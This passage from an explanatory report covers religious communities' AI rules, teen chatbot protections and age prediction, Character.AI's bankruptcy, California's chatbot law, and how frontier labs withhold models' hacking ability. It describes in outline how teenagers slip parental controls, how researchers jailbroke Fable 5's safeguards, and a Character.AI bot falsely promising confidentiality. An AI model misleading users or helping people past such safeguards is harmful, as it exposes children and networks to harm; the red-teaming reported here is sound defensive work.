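But many image tools work from a written description. Users can type anything, and some of these tools can draw legible text, so a determined person could request a poster that answers a question. Asking for a darker sky and then a larger moon also begins to resemble a conversation. The supervisory centre would have to decide whether each program counts as conversational, and review that decision whenever the maker adds a chat window. It would also need a rule about content, because even a tool that can't converse could produce an immodest picture.

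The rule is much harder to enforce on people than on programs. Inspecting an approved design tool won't show that a designer has ChatGPT open beside it. Someone who calls a company's helpline may not know the voice is an AI. Ger also forbids most of what makes AI useful at work, so its followers have at least as much reason as David's friends to use other AI tools. Stronger social discipline may stop them, but no published figures show whether it does.

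Karlin-Stolin, another Hasidic community, drew up rules in 2025 based on age and purpose. Adults may ask AI for specific information they need, but not for entertainment or guidance on religious law. Teenagers may not use it themselves, even with their parents in the room. If they need something from it, a parent asks and passes on a suitable answer, according to Israel National News. These rules interfere less with work than Ger's, but no certifier could test a product against them, because whether a question is necessary or just idle curiosity depends on who is asking.

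### Harm to the community and a way out of it

The rabbis fear more than indecent content. Chuta told Spiriton about a man whose wife had not spoken to him for four months. The husband had found out that she was having heart-to-heart conversations with an AI, and he concluded that she no longer needed him. The story is second-hand, and four months of silence suggests that the couple probably had other troubles. But people with no interest in religion worry about the same thing. One rabbi who attended the Lakewood meeting told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot agreeing with them lose the ability to handle friction with each other. Fader recognised some of the rabbis' objections as ones that secular academics also make.

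Chuta also worries about authority, because a rabbi who knows the person asking gives one ruling, whereas an AI lists every opinion and lets the user pick the easiest. The rabbis in Lakewood objected that AI spares people the effort of studying the Torah, an effort they consider holy in itself. One leader told Keene that he wanted people to open the book and find their own question and answer, even for a short talk at the Sabbath table. Filtering out forbidden subjects would not address either concern.

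*Let's Talk Tech* also argues that a chatbot on a basic phone will influence its user more than the same chatbot in an office. An office worker with internet access uses AI for some tasks and goes to other sites for the news or the weather, while someone whose phone has no internet may turn to the chatbot for everything, so it becomes their "window to the world". The bulletin adds that children are most exposed because they ask more questions. This argument seems plausible, and it explains how a community can allow AI at work and still want it off kosher phones. It also means that the community's other restrictions give the chatbot much of its influence.

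Malki, a 21-year-old from Ramat Gan, was glad of that influence. She told Spiriton that she had grown up in a very insular Hasidic community that taught her to see the outside world as monstrous, and that she was too afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave. She already had internet access, but it hadn't helped her the way AI did. While her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, she began asking an AI about daily life, and later about how growing up in a large family affects people, what work she might do and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She left about a year before the interview and said she couldn't imagine having done it without AI.

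Spiriton presumably chose to interview Malki because her story was striking, so it can't show how often a chatbot helps someone in her position. But it does show what help a working filter might have kept from her. The conversations that helped her overlap with the ones the journalists drew out in Bnei Brak, and the rabbis want filters to prevent both. A certifier testing a filter against the community's standard would count it as a defect if an adult in Malki's position got honest answers about leaving.

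## Chatbots limited for children and teenagers

A kosher phone has the same limits whoever uses it. Large companies instead apply their chatbots' limits for minors to individual accounts, so they have to know or guess that a minor is using the account. A teenager who wants the adult version can often get it by giving a false date of birth.

### What changes for a younger user

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested it before and after the launch. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers use the same app and model as adults. For users known or suspected to be teenagers, ChatGPT gives the model extra instructions, applies classifiers and changes some settings and parts of the interface. All of these limits block things the model can still do.

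Some of the blocks are rules about behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced changes to the under-18 section of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. ChatGPT is supposed to avoid using romantic language with teenagers, making them emotionally dependent on it, or suggesting that it has feelings. The rules also forbid first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. A separate setting, which teenagers can't turn off, reduces gore, risky viral challenges and unhealthy dieting advice.

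Parents get some controls if they link their account to the teenager's. They can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, and Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode that offers hints instead of answers. OpenAI may alert them to signs of suicide risk, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder, but they can't read the chats. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, and the controls with it, at any time.

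For children under 13, Google lets parents switch Gemini on or off in Family Link, its parental control app, so it doesn't need to guess the child's age. On its help page, Google warns that its filters are "not perfect" and asks parents to explain that Gemini is not a person to confide in. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the extra filters kept out some harmful content but let through material that younger children aren't ready for. It recommends that parents always supervise. A child who borrows a parent's account gets no extra filters. To identify minors on ordinary accounts, Google announced in *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents* that it would test a machine-learning model in the US that estimates whether a user is over 18.

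### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out its own age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company did this so that it could protect teenagers and "treat adults like adults".

ChatGPT puts new users who give an age from 13 to 17 straight into its teen version. For other accounts, it estimates the user's age from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the account is used, and how long the account has existed. The estimate can change as these signals build up. If it suggests that the user is under 18, ChatGPT moves the account into the teen version and invites the user to verify their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

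An adult placed under teen protections by mistake can submit a live selfie, a government ID or, in some cases, both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on that account. A 15-year-old who persuades an older sibling to take the selfie would presumably have an adult account from then on.

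When the system mistakes an adult for a child, the adult notices and often complains. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports on adults stuck in teen mode who thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. A child mistaken for an adult has no reason to tell anyone, so OpenAI hears much more about misclassified adults. This gives the company a commercial reason to set the system leniently.

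### How many minors a small error rate lets through

The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder cited this error rate alongside a figure of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Keegan reported in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that people inside the company had worried that minors would gain access to the planned mode, which would include erotic content. OpenAI later postponed it indefinitely.

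Missing 12% of 100 million minors would mean missing 12 million, but that total is probably too high, because the system doesn't need to estimate the age of minors who state it honestly. If half of them do, the system has to find the other 50 million, and at 12% it misses 6 million every week.

OpenAI could catch more minors by restricting accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then restrict more adults too. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, about 900 million of them adults. The table compares a lenient setting with a strict one. The 12% error rate comes from reporting, and the others are invented to show the arithmetic.

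| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% of 50 million = 6 million | 1% of 900 million = 9 million |
| Strict | 2% of 50 million = 1 million | 5% of 900 million = 45 million |

Even the strict setting misses a million minors. It puts 49 million minors in the teen version, but also 45 million adults, so nearly half of the people it moves there are adults. Those adults must either show their face or an ID, or use a chatbot designed for a 15-year-old.

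Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would detect a child using an adult's account. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, in more than 160 chats during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never moved an account into the teen version.

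A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate. These accounts were also new, and the system may need more than a week of history before it moves anyone. But Fowler (2026), writing for the Common Sense institute that ran the tests, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. If ChatGPT mentions that their daughter is 13, parents could also reasonably but wrongly assume that the protections for 13-year-olds are on.

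A teenager who registers as an adult doesn't have to defeat the teen limits. This is closer to substituting another product than to circumventing them. It is like carrying a second phone, except that the second account is free and there is no device for a parent to find.

### Tests of the limits themselves

For accounts that did have the teen protections, Common Sense ran the same prompts before and after the August launch, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT's firmest limit was on romantic and sexual roleplay, and it refused every such request in both periods. That limit still had gaps. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but played the partner when a tester asked whether it was cheating. It was less consistent about violence. When asked to act out a scene with a woman threatening to harm herself, it declined in one sentence and began narrating the scene in the next.

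OpenAI's new rules on emotional dependence seem to have changed ChatGPT's answers very little. Common Sense sent it 168 prompts about friendship and growing up from accounts registered as 13 and 17 years old, and most answers after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both before and after the launch that she didn't have to stop talking to it. A certifier who read the updated rules without testing the product would have recorded an improvement.

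Teenagers could also get round the parental controls without any technical skill. During Study Hours, ChatGPT puts the tag "@study" in front of each message. A student can delete the tag once per chat, and in the tests ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With Study mode off, it did the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% before the launch, though it showed a reminder about studying in 91% of the runs. Quiet Hours were harder to escape, but a teenager could end them by changing the phone's time zone. OpenAI could close both gaps by enforcing the parent's schedule itself, as Common Sense recommends.

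### Alerts and crisis referrals

A certifier of kosher phones mainly checks for things the phone must not do. A teen chatbot must also do some things, such as direct someone in danger to help, so a model that refused every difficult message would fail too.

To test the parental alerts, Common Sense created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each one to a parent. Testers posed as four invented teenagers who disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder within the first few exchanges, and kept talking for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI then told Common Sense that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the delay explains only part of the result.

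In weeks of broader testing, parents received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour. Common Sense concludes that the alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. Four alerts are too few to establish how the system works, but a parent who relied on it would have missed most of what these accounts disclosed. Faster alerts are feasible, since Common Sense has tested mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures.

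The results for crisis referrals were mixed. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of answers to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Hotline referrals for substance use rose from 4% to 58%, but those for depression fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused any of these changes. Either way, a certificate based on the July results would have been out of date by September.

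Common Sense rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The rating reflects the severity of problems as well as their frequency, and ChatGPT generally did not help with self-harm or disordered eating in the tests. Common Sense acknowledges that it didn't measure how far its reviewers agreed with one another. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* reports the same rating for AI toys and discloses that the institute takes money from industry, including some AI makers. In January 2026 Common Sense had joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on children's AI safety. These ties evidently didn't get OpenAI a good rating, but they would be awkward for a formal certifier.

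### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, let users create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to those other people had made. Many of its users were teenagers, and some formed close attachments to the characters. In late 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that the platform had sexually and emotionally abused her son. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that more families sued and that the company settled the cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed sum.

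By then Character.AI had given up on making open-ended chat safe for minors. In 2025 it removed the feature for users under 18, which it called more conservative than its competitors' approach, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Like Ger's ban on conversation with AI, this limit is easy to check, because an examiner can register as a 15-year-old and see whether a conversation starts. But it works only on minors the company can identify.

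Nobody seems to have published figures on where those teenagers went, but they had plenty of alternatives. In a 2026 survey by the Common Sense institute, two thirds of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. Some of Character.AI's users may have moved to ChatGPT, while others may have registered again as adults or stopped. A teenager who wanted emotional support wouldn't necessarily have been safer elsewhere. When Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, all four consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions common among young people.

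The closest large-scale evidence on age limits comes from Australia, which requires social media platforms to keep out users under 16. Meta blocked more than 750,000 under-16 accounts there, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This shows that a company can find many children when the law requires it to. The figure doesn't include children Meta missed or show how many came back with new accounts, so it doesn't measure how many evade the ban. The evidence may also apply poorly to chatbots, because a teenager blocked from one can get similar conversation from another, whereas losing a social media account means losing contact with friends who are still on the platform.

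Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its app and user data up for sale. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company incorporated the day before Character.AI named it in court. A judge made Character.AI reveal the backer, an investment firm in New York. The offer was $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The data covered about 21 million accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The count of minors presumably didn't include teenagers who had registered as adults.

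Forty-two attorneys general opposed the terms. The Justice Department's bankruptcy official had already asked for a privacy ombudsman, but the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, subject to a court hearing, as reported in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). When Character.AI announced the result, it said it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s.

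The ban on open-ended chat was the company's own safety policy, so a new owner may be free to drop it. Anyone who certified such a service would need to examine it again after a sale, as they would after a major change to the product.

### What California requires

California has since passed the most detailed rules on outside checks. Its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material. A July 2025 draft also required regular third-party audits, but the summary of the enacted law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) doesn't mention audits.

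Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same year. The ballot measure from Common Sense and OpenAI followed, but other child safety groups criticised it and the two sponsors paused it. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, as one of 13 bills on children's online safety. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

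Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. A company must either determine each user's age, with help from information from the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the child protections. By default, chatbots keep no memory of earlier conversations with minors, send them no push notifications, and limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. But the daily limit covers only the chatbots that one company controls, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

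The first independent child safety audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released after that date. Companies must repeat them every two years and before any major update that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed policies to comply with the law. The report must document the testing behind the company's safeguards, but the enacted text, as published by CalMatters (2026), doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test the chatbot. An auditor could therefore find a company's procedure for parental alerts sensible without discovering that the alerts don't arrive.

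The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, has become law and taken effect by 1 January 2027. Only the version that applies without AB 1405 has its own rules on auditors, probably because that bill would regulate them separately. Under this version, the company may pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lead auditor must sign under penalty of perjury.

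Parents will see only a high-level summary on the company's website. The state's attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The law doesn't create a certification mark, so parents who want to compare chatbots will have to rely on summaries the companies wrote. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer harm can also sue over some violations.

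Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032. Character.AI, whose app sold for $24.7 million, would almost certainly have been exempt. Strict limits on the largest chatbots could push teenagers towards smaller companies that are also exempt.

### Privacy, information and protection

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. He argued in his veto message, reprinted in a later California Legislature analysis, that the state couldn't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection to a law he did sign, which restricts social media for under-16s, saying it would cut young people off from essential information and experiences.

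A limited chatbot can preserve some of that access. Common Sense found ChatGPT's advice to teenagers about puberty, family conflict and coming out generally age-appropriate, and counted this in its favour. The rabbis who want AI filtered in Bnei Brak would count the advice on coming out as a failure. Two certifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on a chatbot even if they agreed on how it had answered every test question.

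Protecting teenagers also takes away some of their privacy. OpenAI has said that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. To estimate ages, it has to analyse how both teenagers and adults use ChatGPT, including what they talk about. Its systems also have to look for signs of danger in conversations that a teenager may think are private. Users can also lose privacy without becoming safer. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised a consumer-group tester that anything said would stay "just between you and me". The company later put users' chats up for sale.

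Parental alerts are the hardest case. Common Sense wants them to arrive faster and give the time and more detail about the conversation, which would help most parents act. But one of its four invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father. One of the test messages warned that the writer's dad would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense counted the missing alerts on Amara's accounts as failures. Adam's Law makes an exception for teenagers like her. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of telling a parent, and it doesn't have to send an alert that could put the child at risk of serious harm.

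## Public AI models with their hacking ability held back

Chatbot companies withhold some things from users they believe are minors. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reserving their models' strongest hacking skills for users they had vetted.

Removing hacking ability from an AI model would make it safer to sell but much less useful to people who protect software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider can use to make software misbehave, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Criminals write exploits to break into systems, but security workers also write them to prove that a vulnerability is dangerous enough to fix at once.

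In spring 2026, Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that could find flaws and write exploits largely by itself. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it therefore gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work. It has since tried several ways of selling similarly capable models to the public.

### Leaving hacking out of the training

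Anthropic released Opus 4.7 while Mythos Preview was still restricted. During training, it experimented with ways to specifically reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. It also added automatic blocks on high-risk requests.

The training evidently left much of the model's hacking skill intact. To test its safeguards, Anthropic later wrote a set of attack tasks, including ransomware and exploits, designed so that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the gap doesn't show how much skill the special training removed.

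Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on hacking tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is slightly more cautious, describing a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" whose hacking skill probably comes from being more capable overall.

That skill grew quickly anyway. In one test, each model made 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of its attempts, and Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 52.4%. The table compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's figures.

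| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploit | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| New flaw found in open-source software | 61.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| Highest grade for exploiting such a flaw | no targets | 4 targets | 13 targets |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The 61.5% comes from the June system card. The July card gives 38.5% for the same model. These two shares of targets add up to 100%, so someone at Anthropic probably copied the wrong number. Outsiders can catch this kind of error only when the company has published the figure twice.

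Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at exploiting them. Leaving out the training may explain part of that difference, but it hasn't stopped Opus 5 from gaining some ability to exploit flaws. Further general improvements could unintentionally narrow the gap further.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found even less difference between the two. It asked an early version of Opus 5 to take over a simulated company network. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5, though ten attempts are too few to rank them. The network had outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker could make a lot of progress without writing difficult exploits. A certifier who tested only for exploits might therefore overestimate how limited Opus 5 is.

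### Passing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gives Mythos 5 to vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* describes Fable 5 as an attempt to satisfy the many organisations that wanted access while withholding the most dangerous skills.

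Fable 5 has the ability to hack, but safeguards block it entirely. While the model runs, a simple detector reads its internal values and flags suspicious conversations. A separate classifier then examines those conversations and helps decide whether to block them. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Someone who asks Fable 5 for a Firefox exploit should therefore get an attempt from Opus 4.8, which succeeds 8.8% of the time, rather than from Fable 5, which succeeds 88.4% of the time.

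Anthropic tested the switch on 410 attempts to exploit the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. Attempts could last 300 turns, so the safeguards usually triggered early, but the stronger model may already have done some useful work by then.

Because the classifiers fired so consistently, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. That conclusion is reasonable for users who ask openly, but it doesn't cover users who get past the classifiers and reach Mythos 5.

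### OpenAI's tiers for vetted users

A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a less restricted version of a model. OpenAI had one by the time of GPT-5.5, when it offered some defenders a special model, described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains what each tier removes. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen security requests. The model still refuses many requests because of its training. Daybreak Red gives approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and do certain security tasks better.

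OpenAI measured how often each version completed high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login check or gaining administrator access to a computer.

| Version | High-risk requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters added only half a percentage point, so the model's trained refusals were stopping nearly everything on this test. The test measures how often a model responds, not whether its answers work. OpenAI also built it around the kinds of request the Cyber model is meant to answer, so a broader set of security questions would presumably show a smaller gap.

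Like Fable 5, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol has hacking skills that it is blocked from using. On ExploitBench, a hard test of building exploits against Chrome, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better on another exploit test but worse at finding and reporting flaws. The Red tier mostly gives buyers fewer refusals, which OpenAI produced by training the same underlying model a little more.

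OpenAI restricted its next generation of models in the same way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, OpenAI limited access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of Astra, to selected customers in the Red tier.

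Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. These models are a generation apart, so the figures don't show how far GPT-6 Cyber is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which anyone can buy. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity and began fixing soon after hearing about them. A defender using Astra might have missed some of those flaws.

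### What the models can do with the safeguards off

The top level on OpenAI's scale for hacking ability is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can write exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it slowed the release to do more safety testing. In September it rated Astra Critical, a first for its models, and began selling it to the public with safeguards.

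Outside tests support the high rating. The security company Irregular had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attack real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

In December the UK's AI Security Institute published a more alarming result. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra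 succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

A real company would have been harder to attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the AI Security Institute intended. Still, no model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network before April.

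The institute notes that the result doesn't reflect how the models behave in the public products, where their safeguards are on. GPT-6.2 Astra should refuse a member of the public who asks it to break into a company. But the safeguards now have to hold back much more hacking ability than they did in April, and anyone who gets past them completely has a tool that can compromise a hardened network.

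### How much effort it takes to break the safeguards

A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all blocked tasks at once. Anthropic worries more about these than about jailbreaks that unlock a single task, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to start again for every task. The company expects its Fable 5 classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and plans to repair them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

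Test results depended heavily on who was testing. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests using 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, so a certifier who relied on public jailbreaks would have given it a perfect score. The UK institute's experts developed their own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to finish long tasks reliably. Their tests were still running when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

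Anthropic's own automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals, gives a fairer comparison between models. It had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete each short hacking task. Even with their normal safeguards on, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 57%. Fable 5 completed only 5%, so its block was clearly stronger. The Opus 4.7 result is further evidence that reducing the model's hacking skill in training had not removed it.

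Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. In a public competition, they made about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on one of the simpler tasks. Anthropic urges caution about these results, partly because contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself, and they couldn't use heavily automated methods, which criminals could use.

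Specialist firms, which spent more time per person, did somewhat better. Trajectory Labs found one approach that got Opus 4.8, protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm took five days to adapt the approach to the final version of the safeguards, and spent another five days on a different technique without finding a universal jailbreak. It also spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over easily to other tasks.

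OpenAI has published less detail about the effort jailbreaks take, but it reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems might catch some of the 8.5% that the model didn't refuse. But an attacker can keep trying, so 8.5% is not small unless OpenAI notices the attempts and acts on them.

To make repeated jailbreak attempts harder, OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers risky. Two customers can therefore face different limits on the same product, and an examiner with a new, well-behaved account would see only one set of limits. OpenAI also retests Astra with the jailbreaks that earlier testers found, which should keep them from working again after they are fixed.

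### The government restrictions of June 2026

Days after Fable 5 went on sale, researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, found a way around the model's safeguards. Although the discovery came from a partner, the US Commerce Department responded with export controls, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

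The controls were a directive from President Trump's administration that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, much as OpenAI struggles to tell which users are children.

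Officials had worried about hacking by AI since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos earlier in the year. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary, and the government hadn't finished developing the framework when it acted against Anthropic.

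Critics doubted that the jailbreak justified the ban. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that he saw no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. If he was right, the jailbreak got forbidden answers out of Fable 5 but didn't unlock the extra skill that the model shares with Mythos 5.

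On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, though it was meant to be the safer version. This makes more sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a filter that someone had just bypassed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

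OpenAI announced on the same day that it would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 government-approved customers could use it. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for the phased release. It also said such government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default.

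Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing which companies got the newest model with "No law. No process. No oversight." Nobody outside the government could check their choices, because OpenAI hadn't named the customers.

The controls on Anthropic's models ended around 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the reported bypass, and it put Fable 5 back on sale after about three weeks offline. The repair took no longer than that, and some of the time was spent on negotiations. The 99% figure covers only the one bypass Anthropic already knew about.

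Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would give government partners earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Anthropic said that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared grading system based on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing skill, how many tasks it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. It also invited researchers to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a system would have let Stamos and the Commerce Department argue about the same measurement.

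How the limit on GPT-5.6 Sol ended is less clear. OpenAI had expected a wider release within weeks. By 10 August, the company said it was running the model in production with filters on security requests, and it was offering approved defenders a version without those filters. The list of 20 customers apparently no longer applied by then.

### Refused defenders and looser filters

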